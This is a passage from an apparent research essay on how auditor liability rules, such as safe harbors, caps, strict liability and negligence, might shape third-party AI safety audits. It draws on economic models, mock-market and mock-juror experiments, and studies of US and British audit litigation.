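Dye (1993), in *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth*, brought the auditor's wealth into the theory. In his model, an audit fee pays for both the information in the audit and the right to claim some of the auditor's wealth if the audit proves substandard. A richer auditor's signature is worth more because there is more to claim, and it should also be more reliable because the auditor has more to lose. Lennox (1999), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Size*, compared two explanations for why large auditors are more accurate, that they have more wealth to lose ("deep pockets") and that they are protecting their reputations, and found more support for the first.

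Dye's model also shows how a tougher professional standard can lead to worse audits. In the model, an auditor can be held liable only for falling short of the standard. Suppose a firm that falls short has a 2 percent chance of losing everything. With $20 million in assets, its expected loss is $400,000. It will comply if compliance costs an extra $300,000, but if a stricter standard raises that cost to $500,000, it does better to cut corners and risk a lawsuit. A firm with $1 billion has an expected loss of $20 million and complies in both cases. *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality* similarly finds that some low-skilled auditors lower the quality of their work when the standard rises.

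A safe harbor that protected AI auditors who followed a set procedure could work like the standard in this model. Even thinly capitalized firms would have a reason to follow the procedure if it were affordable, but they might ignore a very demanding one because they have little to lose if sued.

A firm's assets are also partly its own choice. *Incorporation and the Audit Market* (Dye, 1995) examines what happens when auditors with unlimited personal liability are allowed to form limited liability companies. It finds that the richest auditors incorporate, take wealth out of their companies and earn higher profits, while the poorest earn less or leave the market. A large accounting firm could do something similar by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with $20 million in capital. In the example above, the firm would then offer the reasonable assurance it had declined to give, without any change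 in the law, though developers and the public might trust the subsidiary's signature less.

In Gao and Zhang's model, strict standards can also reduce auditors' expertise. An auditor learns, after accepting a client but before starting work, whether it would have to pay for a failure. If it would not, it has no financial reason to do any work, so a required minimum is useful. But a minimum also forces careful auditors to do checks they know are pointless, which makes expertise less valuable to them. Over time they acquire less of it, and audits can become both more expensive and worse. The best standard is looser when the task is complex. This is a reason for caution in AI safety, where a detailed checklist might make lawsuits more predictable before anyone knows which checks matter.

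Both auditors and investors may even benefit from the lack of precise AI standards. In *The economics of auditing standards*, Ye modeled how each group would choose a standard's toughness and precision. Both prefer a precise standard if they can also choose its toughness, but a vaguer one if the toughness is fixed too high or too low.

### Who pays for the risk

Auditors have long argued that heavy liability makes them reject risky clients. In *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions*, Laux and Newman examine that argument with a model in which an entrepreneur needs investors' money for a new project and asks an auditor to take the engagement. The auditor spends money evaluating the entrepreneur, then accepts or rejects the engagement. Because the evaluation can be wrong, the auditor may reject a good client, and Laux and Newman study how often this happens.

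How liability changes what auditors will do depends on who receives the damages they pay. Suppose a change in the law raises the damages investors can expect from the auditor by $1 million. Because investors are better protected, they offer the entrepreneur terms that are $1 million better, and the entrepreneur can pass that gain to the auditor through a higher fee. Laux and Newman call this the triangle effect. The higher damages also lead the auditor to do a better audit, which makes the engagement more valuable to the entrepreneur. The entrepreneur therefore raises the fee by more than the extra damages, and the auditor evaluates clients more carefully and rejects fewer good ones.

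Lawyers' fees, criminal penalties and damage to the auditor's reputation have the opposite effect. If these cost the auditor another $1 million, investors receive none of it, so they have no reason to improve their terms. The entrepreneur can still pay the auditor a higher fee, but better terms from investors no longer offset it, so rejections rise.

Stricter law usually increases both damages and these other costs. In the model, auditors therefore reject the fewest good clients under moderately strict law, and more when the law is very weak or very strict. This implies that a cap on damages could be the wrong remedy for refusals, because lower damages would increase rejections in this model, whereas a rule that ended weak lawsuits early would reduce them by saving legal costs.

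This reasoning works for AI only when the people who might collect damages also do business with the developer. An investor or a hospital buying an AI system might pay more if it could sue the auditor. Someone injured by a cyberattack that used the system cannot offer the developer better terms in return for the right to sue. When bystanders are harmed, damages are therefore a real cost to the developer and the auditor, just as lawyers' fees are. This makes the auditors' own argument much stronger than it is in Laux and Newman's setting.

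Auditor liability can also affect how much risk investors take. Chou (2014), in *An Analytical Study of Accounting Education, Audit Quality, and Legal Liability*, builds on a 1997 model by Rachel Schwartz that compared strict liability, under which an auditor pays for a failure however careful it was, with a vague negligence rule. As Chou summarizes the model, investors put too much money into projects under both rules if damages repay what they invested. For example, a $100 project that has a 60 percent chance of returning $150, and otherwise returns nothing, is worth $90. But if investors have already paid the audit fee and have an even chance of recovering their $100 from the auditor after a failure, the project is worth $110 to them. Schwartz's solution was to make damages independent of the amount invested. When King and Schwartz (2000), in *An Experimental Investigation of Auditors'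 Liability*, tested the rules on volunteers, behavior mostly moved in the predicted direction, but not by the predicted amounts.

A company could deploy an AI system more widely because a wealthy auditor would share the cost of a disaster. A fixed cap on the auditor's liability would limit this, since the company would bear all losses above the cap.

In Schwartz's model, neither the company nor the investors know whether the project is good. *Auditors' Liability, Investments and Capital Markets* (Deng, Melumad and Shibano, 2012) instead assumes that the company knows more than its investors, which is closer to an AI developer's position. In that model, more liability reduces audit failures and makes capital cheaper for new projects, but fewer profitable projects go ahead. Chou attributes the drop in profitable projects to auditors becoming more conservative and turning down good companies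 along with bad ones.

These conflicting results are typical of the field. *The Theory of Auditing Economics* (Ye, 2023), a review of the theoretical research, concludes that more liability may or may not increase auditors' effort, investment and the overall benefit to society, depending on the conditions. The models deal with how hard auditors work and which clients they accept. None of those described here lets the auditor choose between limited and reasonable assurance, so the prediction that liability pushes firms toward the weaker report rests on reasoning like that in the worked example. That prediction depends on courts being much more willing to hold the signer of a strong opinion liable than the signer of a weaker one.

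### Gatekeepers and capped strict liability

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct. Accountants are the standard example. An AI auditor would be another if a developer could not release a model, or would find it hard to sell one, without the auditor's signature.

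Some scholars saw little need for liability. Choi (1998), in *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers*, argued that contracts alone often give certifiers enough reason to screen products accurately, while accepting that markets may fail. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to the liability of the company and the individuals responsible deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. That is hard to establish, especially when a new liability is added to existing ones. *Multiple Gatekeepers* criticizes the theory for assuming that only one gatekeeper acts on a transaction, when there are usually several and they depend on one another. An AI developer may likewise use one firm to test its models and another to check its procedures, and a court would have to decide which should have caught a failure.

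Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, described how liability can drive away careful clients and leave reckless ones. Suppose an auditor expects to pay $300,000 in damages if it audits a careful developer and $2.7 million if it audits a reckless one, but cannot tell them apart. It adds the average, $1.5 million, to both fees. The careful developer may decide that the audit is not worth the price, while the reckless one pays because it badly needs the signature. Hamdani weighed this effect against the incentive that liability gives auditors to monitor their clients and stop misconduct. An auditor with good access to a developer could tell which kind it was and set the fee to match, so the danger is greatest where audits are shallow.

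The law professors Frank Partnoy, in 2001, and John Coffee, in 2004, both proposed strict liability with a cap because they wanted auditors to act more like insurers of the accounts they certified. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) gives their shared reasons. Reputation alone is not enough, because an auditor may find it profitable to use up its good reputation like any other asset. Litigating whether an auditor took due care is also expensive. The cap is needed because unlimited strict liability would make auditing unprofitable.

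Coffee would have capped the auditor's liability at a multiple, such as ten times, of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client. Partnoy preferred to limit it to a percentage of whatever the client had to pay investors. The auditor and client would agree on the percentage and publish it, subject to a legal minimum.

Coffee doubted that such bargaining would work. With only four large accounting firms left, he expected little competition to offer more than the minimum, and he thought managers might prefer an auditor with little at stake because it would be easier to win over. Partnoy took the concern about managers seriously, and wanted a minimum for that reason. But he argued that a published percentage would help smaller firms compete and give investors a simple number showing how strongly the auditor backed the accounts. In a later paper, *Why Do Auditors Fail?*,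 Coffee returned to the possibility that managers want a deferential and perfunctory audit.

Partnoy objected mainly that Coffee's cap ignores the size of the harm. An auditor would face the same maximum for a large fraud as for a much smaller one, and would take too little care over the large one. He also argued that auditors would find it harder to charge risky clients more, since a higher fee would raise the cap. This objection seems weak when failures are rare. With a cap of ten times the fee, an extra $100,000 in fees raises the auditor's maximum loss by $1 million. If the auditor misses a failure 0.5 percent of the time, its expected loss rises by $5,000.

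Suppose a developer pays its auditor $1 million a year. Coffee's plan would cap the auditor's liability at $10 million, whatever the loss. Under Partnoy's plan, an auditor with a 5 percent share would owe $50 million if the developer had to pay $1 billion, and $5 billion if it had to pay $100 billion. Coffee had objected that a percentage could bankrupt auditors. Partnoy replied that such sums were unrealistic, because settlements in securities class actions then averaged about $15 million to $25 million and the largest was $3.5 billion. That reply doesn't apply to AI, where the feared losses include mass casualties. For catastrophic risks, Coffee's cap would do more to keep auditors in business, but it would leave them with little financial reason to worry about the worst outcomes.

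Strict liability of either kind could reverse the choice between levels of assurance. In the worked example, reasonable assurance cost more to sign only because courts held its signer liable six times as often. If every signer had to pay whenever it missed a failure, the more thorough provider would pay less. The expected payout on a $1 billion loss would be $10 million for limited assurance and $5 million for reasonable assurance, or $100,000 and $50,000 with a $10 million cap. But if the law exempted limited assurance, as the SEC's rule does for accountants' reviews of interim accounts, providers would have even more reason to prefer limited assurance.

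### Unknown odds and shared failures

The calculations so far assume that the auditor knows how likely a failure is. Audit firms can estimate this for bankruptcies and lawsuits from long records, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. Suppose the chance that a reasonable-assurance audit misses a $1 billion failure could be anywhere from 0.01 to 5 percent. The wealthy firm's expected payout is then between $30,000 and $15 million, and the firm cannot tell whether a $1 million margin would cover it. With a $50 million cap, the range is $1,500 to $750,000. The firm can then accept the work without knowing the odds, because even the highest expected payout is below its margin. This is a better argument for a cap than the size of the expected payout, because a higher fee could cover a large expected payout if anyone could calculate it.

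Uncertainty about the law can also distort how much work auditors do. Chou describes a 2012 model by Jochen Bigus in which an auditor dislikes risk and cannot be sure what a vague negligence rule requires. The auditor may do extra work to rule out the worst outcome, or may do less because it could escape a lawsuit anyway. If the possible damages are large enough, it tends to do too much work. Most models assume that auditors care only about average profit, so they leave out this caution and the fear of ruin.

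Insurance would help protect auditors from ruin if insurers could price the risk. Feess and Nell (1998) showed that strict liability can lead both a company's manager and its auditor to take the right amount of care, even if nobody can observe their efforts. Their solution requires audit fees that depend on the outcome and insurance premiums equal to the expected payout, which insurers can set only if they can estimate that payout.

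If ten developers rely on the same safety test, a flaw in it could make all ten audit opinions wrong at once. Suppose a firm with $2.5 billion in assets has signed ten reasonable assurance opinions, each with a 0.15 percent annual chance of a $1 billion award. If the risks are independent, the firm goes bankrupt only if it faces at least three awards in the same year, which has a less than one in a million chance of happening. If all ten opinions fail together, the firm has a 0.15 percent chance of owing $10 billion. For the specialist with $20 million, shared failure reduces the annual chance of ruin from 1.5 percent to 0.15 percent, because a single award is enough to bankrupt it and further awards in the same year add nothing. Shared failures therefore make large firms and insurers more reluctant to take on this work, and judgment-proof firms less reluctant. A $50 million cap on each opinion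 would still leave the large firm owing $500 million if all ten failed, so a cap would have to limit the total as well.

Financial auditors already have some trouble insuring against very large claims. According to *Securitizing Audit Failure Risk* (2007), people often cite the scarcity of insurance as a reason to cap auditors' damages, and audit firms resort to insuring themselves through affiliates they own. The article proposes that the firms issue catastrophe bonds, which would spread the risk among capital-market investors. Those investors would need an estimate of the odds of a very large claim before they could price the bonds.

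The standard model also treats a failed project as evidence that the auditor was wrong to approve it. A disaster is weaker evidence that an auditor was wrong to say a developer followed its frontier AI framework, because a disaster and a breach of the framework can each happen without the other. The chance that a court holds the auditor liable after a disaster would then depend on whether the court treats the opinion as a statement about procedures or as a promise of safety, and the auditor cannot look up that probability either.

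## Experiments with mock audit markets and mock jurors

The economic models assume that auditors can work out what a lawsuit would cost them, and that courts are harder on careless auditors than on careful ones. Experimenters have tested both assumptions. In mock audit markets, students play auditors for real money. In mock trials, people read about an audit that missed a problem and decide whether the auditor is to blame.

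### Students who play auditors

The earliest of these markets compared legal rules. In *Negligence versus Strict Liability Regimes in Auditing* (1990, published in a journal in 1992), Dopuch and King compared a rule under which auditors pay only when careless with one under which they pay after any failure. In *An Experimental Investigation of Alternative Damage-Sharing Liability Regimes with an Auditing Perspective* (1994), Dopuch, King and Schatzberg studied rules for dividing damages among defendants. In *The Impact of Legal Liability Regimes and Differential Client Risk* (1998), Gramling, Schatzberg and colleagues added the decision whether to accept a client. These experiments varied the expected cost of litigation and held the cost of audit work fixed. In *Uncertain Litigation Cost and Seller Behavior* (1998), Zhang, Church and Ackert summarize them as showing that legal rules can substantially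 affect economic efficiency.

Zhang and colleagues varied the cost of the work instead. They ran 12 sessions, each with six business and economics students. In each of 30 rounds, the students made sealed offers to examine a project that was equally likely to earn $11 or lose $10, and computerized buyers hired the five cheapest. Each hired student then chose quick or careful work. Quick work cost $0.50 and passed a bad project 60 percent of the time. Careful work cost between $1.50 and $3.50, depending on the session, and passed a bad project 40 percent of the time. A student who passed a bad project was liable for the buyer's loss 90 percent of the time after quick work and 40 percent after careful work.

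In half the sessions each side paid its own legal costs, as is usual in the United States, and in the rest the loser paid both sides' costs, as in Britain. The table compares the expected cost of a job, including lawsuits, with what the students did.

| Legal costs | Price of careful work | Expected total cost, quick work | Expected total cost, careful work | How often students chose careful work | Average fee offer, compared with the lower expected cost |
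|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays | $1.50 | $2.57 | $2.28 | Slightly over half the time | 17% above |
| Each side pays | $2.50 | $2.57 | $3.28 | Slightly under a third | 18% above |
| Each side pays | $3.50 | $2.57 | $4.28 | Slightly under a third | 44% above |
| Loser pays | $1.50 | $3.20 | $2.30 | Slightly under half | 7% below |
| Loser pays | $2.50 | $3.20 | $3.30 | Slightly under half | 11% above |
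| Loser pays | $3.50 | $3.20 | $4.30 | Under a tenth | 5% below |

The students responded to liability, but not very accurately. In the fourth row, careful work saved 90 cents a job, yet they chose it less than half the time. In the fifth row the difference was only ten cents, so an even split was not a serious mistake. They were also poor at settling claims. When each side paid its own costs, a liable student should have offered the buyer either $7.50 or nothing, but only 26 percent of offers fitted that pattern. Most of the others were between the two amounts, and the buyer always rejected those.

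Students seem to have based their fees on the cost they were sure of. When each side paid its own legal costs, only 13 of 1,080 offers were below the cost of careful work. When the loser paid, the cost of lawsuits was harder to estimate, and fees often fell below the full expected cost of the job. In one session they averaged $2.22, about a dollar below that cost. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the added uncertainty, though with two sessions in each row, one unusual group of six can change an average a lot.

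This is some evidence against the idea that auditors who cannot estimate their liability will refuse to sign. The auditors in this experiment sometimes charged too little for that liability instead, and none of the 72 students ever sat out a round. But they had little reason to sit out, because each received $10 for taking part and did not have to cover any losses. In effect they were judgment-proof, and the models predict that judgment-proof auditors will be willing to sign.

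Participants in Koch and Schunk's *Limiting Liability* faced real losses. Under limited liability, they could pay any damages from the fee they had received for turning up, according to an earlier version, *Limiting Auditor Liability*. Under unlimited liability, they could lose their own money, and they were more averse to both risk and ambiguity, meaning risks whose odds they did not know. In a related paper, *The case for limited auditor liability*, Koch and Schunk conclude that limited liability can lead to an efficient amount of audit work and that unlimited liability leads to too much.

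Of these experiments, Koch and Schunk's come closest to testing a liability cap, and their results support one. The results also fit the theory that an auditor who fears ruin and faces vague rules will check too much. But checking too much is different from refusing the engagement, and an amount of checking that is wasteful for a small loss in an experiment might be too little for a catastrophe.

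*Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules* (Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter, 2016) gives a reason to be careful with liability caps when the odds of an accident are unknown. Participants ran a firm that could cause a technological disaster and chose how much to spend on preventing one. With limited liability and known odds, they spent a lot on average, but they spent less when the odds were ambiguous. Because they played the company that could cause the disaster, the result applies more directly to an AI developer than to its auditor.

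Liability may also affect whether an auditor signs something it knows to be false. *Credibility of Financial Reporting and Auditor Independence Under Alternative Legal Systems* (Yu, 2006) describes an experiment in which an auditor who discovered poor results could still approve a manager's favorable report. An auditor that approved the report received a side payment of 2,800 experimental dollars and kept future business worth 6,000, but a court could later award damages of 14,500. Under a negligence rule, a court would hold an auditor who had done careful work liable 40 percent of the time if the company failed. On Yu's figures, that auditor would gain about 1,700 on average by approving the false report. Under strict liability, the chance of being held liable rose to 75 percent, and the auditor would lose about 1,300 on average. Yu's preliminary results generally matched the predictions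 of Yu's model. A safe harbor that made courts much less likely to hold signers liable could therefore increase the number of strong opinions by making it profitable to sign false ones.

### How jurors treat vague standards

A precise accounting standard might require a company to record a lease as a debt if it covers at least 75 percent of the asset's life, while an imprecise one might require this if it covers "most" of that life. Auditors have worried that imprecise standards invite juries to second-guess them. Kadous and Mercer (2012), in *Can Reporting Norms Create a Safe Harbor*, tested this on 749 mock jurors, varying the standard, how aggressive the client's accounts were, and what other companies in the industry did.

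In the lease example, a company that leaves an 80 percent lease off its books breaks the precise standard. Jurors returned fewer verdicts against the auditor in this case when the standard was vague, especially if other companies did the same. The precise standard allows a company to leave out a 70 percent lease. In that case, jurors were harsher under the vague standard, but only if the company was more aggressive than the rest of its industry. Kadous and Mercer conclude that under a vague standard, following the industry's norm seems to protect the auditor much as a safe harbor would.

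This matters for AI safety, where the criteria for judging developers are still unsettled. If a developer has promised only "appropriate testing" and its competitors all run eight tests, an auditor who accepts eight may be fairly safe from a negligence verdict even if eight is far too few, while an auditor who accepts six is exposed to one. Vague criteria would then deter firms from signing for developers who lag behind the industry, but would do little to make the industry more careful. The protection also depends on a norm existing. Kadous and Mercer set the norm themselves, whereas lawyers in an AI case could argue at length about whether a handful of companies with different practices have one.

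The standards in this experiment governed the client's accounts rather than the auditor's own work, so they correspond to the developer's framework. A precise auditing standard might affect jurors differently.

Later results are mixed. *Are Juries More Likely to Second-Guess Auditors under Imprecise Accounting Standards* again finds more second-guessing under a vague standard when the client's accounts are conservative, and less when they are aggressive. But in *Does the Change to Principles-Based Accounting Increase Juror Assessments of Auditor Liability*, Sennetti and colleagues found that people called for jury service at a county court judged auditors more negatively under the vaguer, principles-based standard.

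The designs may explain the difference. Sennetti and colleagues varied the standard and the size of the loss but not how aggressive the accounts were, and Kadous and Mercer's results suggest that the aggressiveness of the accounts can reverse the effect of a vague standard. An experiment with only one set of accounts may show only half of the pattern. Nobody can predict from these studies whether vague criteria would raise or lower an AI auditor's liability without knowing how the developer compared with its peers.

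### Warnings, and the price of doing more

Under newer rules, audit reports can include a paragraph on critical audit matters, the parts of the audit that required especially difficult judgments. Brasel, Doxey and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Disclosure Preceding Negative Outcomes*, found that a paragraph on the area that later went wrong could lower jurors' judgments of the auditor's liability, because investors had received a warning. Auditors had feared the opposite, that these paragraphs would give juries written proof that they had known where the trouble was. Jurors were also harsher if the report stated that there were no critical matters than if it named an unrelated one.

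Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski (2016) argued in *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision* that jurors are reluctant to find auditors negligent under a precise accounting standard because they think the auditor had little choice. They found that critical audit matter paragraphs weaken this protection. An Alabama dissertation, *Effects of the concept release on the auditor's reporting model*, found that a paragraph emphasizing significant accounts and estimates made guilty verdicts more likely.

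Some of this conflict probably comes from how specific the paragraph was. A specific warning about the figure that turned out to be false gives investors a chance to protect themselves. A general list of important accounts gives them little to act on, but lets a plaintiff argue that the auditor knew where to look. Who gives the warning also matters. In an experiment described in Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors*, people blamed auditors more for investors' losses when the company's managers had disclosed serious doubt about its survival, since the auditor should then have seen the failure coming. AI developers publish many warnings about their own models, and these could increase the blame on an auditor in the same way.

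An AI auditor might reduce its liability without reducing the level of assurance by adding a specific warning to a strong opinion, for instance that the tests for biological weapons risk relied heavily on expert judgment. But in *The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty*, Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues (2020) found that such warnings lowered confidence in the financial accounts among MBA students, financial analysts and attorneys before any error came to light. A warning to investors also would not help a bystander who never reads the report.

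Jurors do not seem to apply a fixed standard of care, so more thorough work may not protect an auditor from a negligence verdict. Kadous (2000), in *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations*, found that the consequences of an audit failure can affect the standard jurors apply to the auditor, although the size of the loss made no difference in the county court experiment. Maksymov and Nelson (2017), in *Malleable Standards of Care Required by Jurors When Assessing Auditor Negligence*, varied the size of the sample the auditor had tested and found that jurors' idea of sufficient care changed with the audit they were judging. Reffett (2010) found that auditors who had investigated a fraud risk in more depth faced more liability when they missed the fraud.

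If AI cases went the same way, a firm giving reasonable assurance would get less legal protection from its extra work than it should under the negligence rule, and careful work would help it least after the worst disasters. Brown, Majors and Peecher (2020), in *Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment*, describe jurors as too harsh on audit firms when fraud emerges after a clean opinion. One remedy they examined is an "auditor judgment rule", which would forbid jurors to second-guess a judgment the auditor made in good faith and on a reasonable basis.

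Mock trials simulate only a late stage of a lawsuit. Judges dismiss many claims against auditors before a jury hears them, and most of the rest settle. Lawyers negotiate settlements with a possible verdict in mind, but Pickerd and Piercey found in 2021 that uncertainty in an accounting estimate affects the auditor's risk differently in a settlement than in a jury trial. A firm therefore cannot tell from a mock verdict how likely it is to end up paying, or how much.

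### The choice between levels of assurance

Hardly any of this research varies the level of assurance. *Managing Expectations* (Hales and colleagues, 2025) does so for companies' sustainability reports, comparing MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, with experienced auditors. The students had more confidence in a report with reasonable assurance than in one with limited assurance. But compared with the auditors, they did not lower their confidence enough when assurance was limited.

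A developer has less reason to pay for reasonable assurance if the public trusts limited assurance almost as much, which could keep strong opinions rare even if nobody feared a lawsuit. That trust could also make limited assurance riskier to sign than it looks, because jurors who overestimate what a limited report promised might treat its signer much like the signer of a strong opinion. The argument that liability pushes firms toward weaker reports depends on courts treating the two kinds of signer very differently.

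None of these experiments tests that directly. Hales and colleagues measured confidence, not liability; the juror studies compared versions of an ordinary audit; and Koch and Schunk varied the signer's liability without offering a choice of report. One direct test would show mock jurors the same missed failure under a limited and a reasonable assurance report. Another would let experienced auditors, with and without a liability cap, choose which report to offer and at what fee, or decline the work. Even then, participants would have only a few dollars at stake, far less than partners who could lose their firm.

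## Statistical studies of audits before and after liability changed

Partners in real audit firms risk their livelihoods when they sign, and the law on who can sue them has changed several times, so researchers have compared audits before and after those changes. A simple comparison can mislead because the economy and the profession's rules also change. The better studies therefore add a group of auditors whom the legal change did not affect, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose auditors in one state issue warnings to investors for 40 percent of troubled clients before a reform and 30 percent after it, while the share in other states falls from 40 to 36 percent. The reform's estimated effect is the ten-point fall minus the four-point fall elsewhere, or a fall of six percentage points.

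### How often investors sue auditors, and what auditors pay

*The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) examined 4,682 securities class actions that shareholders filed in US federal courts between January 1996 and June 2016. Auditors were defendants 540 times, or about 26 times a year. The annual number peaked at 54 in 2002 and fell to 4 in 2014.

| Year of filing | Auditors sued | Share of resolved claims in which the auditor paid | Known payments by auditors |
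|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–1998 | 73 | 77% | $760 million |
| 1999–2001 | 97 | 70% | $876 million |
| 2002–2004 | 137 | 60% | $1,375 million |
| 2005–2007 | 67 | 54% | $260 million |
| 2008–2010 | 86 | 35% | $275 million |
| 2011–2013 | 67 | 38% | $21 million |
| 2014–June 2016 | 13 | 33% | $1 million |

Auditors' known payments total $3.57 billion, about 7 percent of what all defendants paid in the same cases. This total is an underestimate, because Honigsberg and colleagues could not find the auditor's share of 77 settlements, and 11 of the later cases were still open. When an auditor paid anything, the median amount was $3.5 million. The largest payment was Ernst & Young's $335 million over Cendant's accounts, and nine of the ten largest came from suits filed between 1998 and 2003.

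Between 2002 and 2015, auditors paid about $1.9 billion to settle federal class actions by shareholders, or roughly 1 percent of the approximately $179 billion they earned in audit fees. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, estimated in 2008 that lawsuits cost audit firms about 15 percent of their revenue. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first excludes lawyers' fees and all other kinds of lawsuit. If lawyers' fees account for much of the gap, they may lead auditors to refuse more clients. In Laux and Newman's model, legal costs, unlike damages paid to investors, make auditors reject more clients. These averages also don't show that lawsuits occasionally ruin a firm. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest American audit firm, went bankrupt in 1990 because of costly lawsuits.

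To test whether better audits explain why the suits became rarer, Honigsberg and colleagues looked at 793 cases from 2002 to 2016 in which a company corrected its accounts and cut its reported profit by at least a tenth. Investors sued the auditor within a year in about 2 percent of these cases, and the company's managers in 10 percent. Even after corrections this serious, auditors were about two percentage points less likely to be sued from 2012 onward than before.

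Part of the explanation is a Supreme Court ruling, *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011). The judges held that only someone with "ultimate authority" over a statement makes it for purposes of a securities fraud claim. Federal courts in some western and southeastern states had let investors sue an auditor who took a substantial part in preparing the company's false statements. Courts in other regions already required a false statement by the auditor, so the ruling changed less there. Using fewer than 60 suits, Honigsberg and colleagues found that judges became more likely to dismiss fraud claims against auditors, and settlements fell, in the regions where the law changed most compared with elsewhere. *Auditor Settlements of Securities Class Actions* (Park, 2017) found no link between narrower liability and the size of settlements in 554 suits, but all of those suits predated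 *Janus*.

The ruling gives auditors little protection for what they sign. Before it, plaintiffs in more than half of the suits in the affected regions accused the auditor of helping with the company's statements. Afterwards, every suit was based on the auditor's own report. The ruling therefore widened the advantage that private advisers already had over firms that sign public opinions.

A procedural change had less effect. In 2007 the Supreme Court tried to settle how strong the evidence of intent in an investor's initial complaint must be. Honigsberg and colleagues found no clear change in dismissals in the regions where the new test differed from the old one, possibly because judges kept applying their previous standards. A safe harbor that only asks judges to read complaints more strictly might have a similarly small effect.

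Cornerstone Research's *Accounting Class Action Filings and Settlements* reports that investors filed 34 accounting-related class actions in 2025, down from 57 in 2024 and the fewest since tracking began. Settlements of older cases rose to $1.5 billion. These figures cover all defendants and do not count auditors separately. A case is included if the first complaint alleges faulty accounts, faulty auditing or weak internal controls, according to The D&O Diary's *2025 Accounting-Related Securities Suit Filings Decreased, Settlement Value Increased* (2026). The SEC publicly began no enforcement actions against audit firms in 2025, after seven in 2024 and 17 in 2023, according to *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws*.

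Investor lawsuits are therefore a smaller threat to American auditors than they were around 2000, so a firm that cites that period as a reason not to sign is relying on old evidence. But these numbers exclude claims by people injured by a product, which are the claims an AI assurance provider has most reason to fear.

### Accepting and keeping clients

Krishnan and Krishnan (1997) found that American companies whose auditors had resigned posed a higher risk of litigation than companies that had dismissed their auditors. Shu (2000) estimated how likely investors were to sue each company from facts such as its size, growth and share price, and found that auditors were more likely to resign as this risk rose, and also when a client no longer suited their usual business. Later studies, such as Sun and Liu (2011), used Shu's model to measure litigation risk.

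Both studies compared risky clients with safer ones under the same law. A company that investors are likely to sue is often short of money and may have poor records or dishonest managers, any of which could make an auditor leave even if nobody could sue. The results show that auditors avoid risky clients, but they cannot show how much of this is due to fear of lawsuits.

Auditors also charge riskier clients more. *Pricing of Risky Initial Audit Engagements* compares first-year fees for companies that had just changed auditors. The Big 4 accounting firms charged 45 percent more when the company had reported a disagreement with its previous auditor or a similar warning sign, and fees for these companies stayed significantly higher for at least three years. Smaller firms charged no such premium. This fits the theory that firms with more to lose demand more for the same risk, though the Big 4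 may also have more power to raise prices. The study includes only companies that found a new auditor, so it cannot measure how many firms turned the work down first.

Jones and Raghunandan (1998) and Choi, Doogar and Ganguly (2004) studied whether large American audit firms became more or less willing to take risky clients as the legal climate changed. The 1995 Act that limited investors' fraud suits applied to every American auditor of listed companies at once. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, point out that studies of the Act, including that of Choi and colleagues, therefore had no unaffected group for comparison. The major firms had also become limited liability partnerships at about the same time, which gave them a second reason to accept more risk.

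Lennox and Li found a better test in Britain. If a firm with unlimited liability had $50 million in assets and lost a $150 million case, its partners could have to pay the other $100 million out of their own homes and savings, even if they had never worked on the audit. Partners had reason to worry, because open claims against Britain's six largest firms had risen from 3 in 1983 to 627 in 1993. From 2001, British firms could become limited liability partnerships, which protected the personal assets of all partners except the negligent one. The firm's own assets were still at risk.

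The study covers 95 audit firms and 392,987 audits from 1999 to 2008. Of these firms, 38 switched to limited liability and 57 kept unlimited liability. Firms that switched took on relatively more listed companies, whose auditors face a greater risk of lawsuits because more people rely on the accounts. Before the switch, these firms earned an average of 5.8 percent of their audit fees from listed companies. Afterwards that share rose by 2.7 percentage points compared with firms that had not switched. The clients of firms that switched also became more indebted, but the firms' total number of clients did not change significantly.

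This is the best evidence that protection from liability makes auditors accept riskier work. Its main weakness is that the firms chose whether and when to switch. A firm that already planned to win more listed clients would have had a reason to seek protection first, and the comparison cannot fully rule out this explanation.

Some audit firms did not switch to limited liability partnerships, which must publish their accounts and, in most cases, let another firm audit them. Of the 11 non-adopters that answered a questionnaire, eight said that keeping their finances private was an important reason for not switching. These tended to be smaller firms with fewer listed clients, so they had less to fear from lawsuits. For them, a fairly modest loss of privacy mattered more than the threat to their partners' personal wealth.

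An AI assessor set up as an ordinary company already gives its owners this kind of protection. The British result is therefore better evidence of why specialists might be willing to enter the market than of what a cap on the company's own liability would add.

### What the auditor reports

When auditors have substantial doubt that a client can stay in business, they add a going-concern warning to their report. Managers dislike these warnings, which can frighten lenders. But auditors who have warned investors are harder to blame if the company then fails. Liability can therefore lead auditors to report more bad news while still signing opinions. The warning does not reduce the level of assurance on the accounts from reasonable to limited.

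Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, audit reports, and the Reform Act*, examined the last audit reports of 383 American companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. After the 1995 Act made fraud suits harder to bring, auditors were less likely to have warned that a company might fail, even allowing for its size, its financial condition and the time between the report and the bankruptcy. Warnings became less likely even though the Act also wrote the duty to assess a company's survival into law, which should have produced more of them. They concluded in a summary for the Journal of Accountancy that auditors had become less worried about litigation.

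Their study also had no comparison group that the Act did not affect, so something else could have caused the fall in the 1990s. Many things affect how readily auditors warn. Rickling, Bitter and West list the Enron scandal, the reforms of 2002 and the financial crisis among the events that researchers have linked to changes. *The Global Financial Crisis*, for example, reports that auditors became more likely to warn before a bankruptcy after that crisis began.

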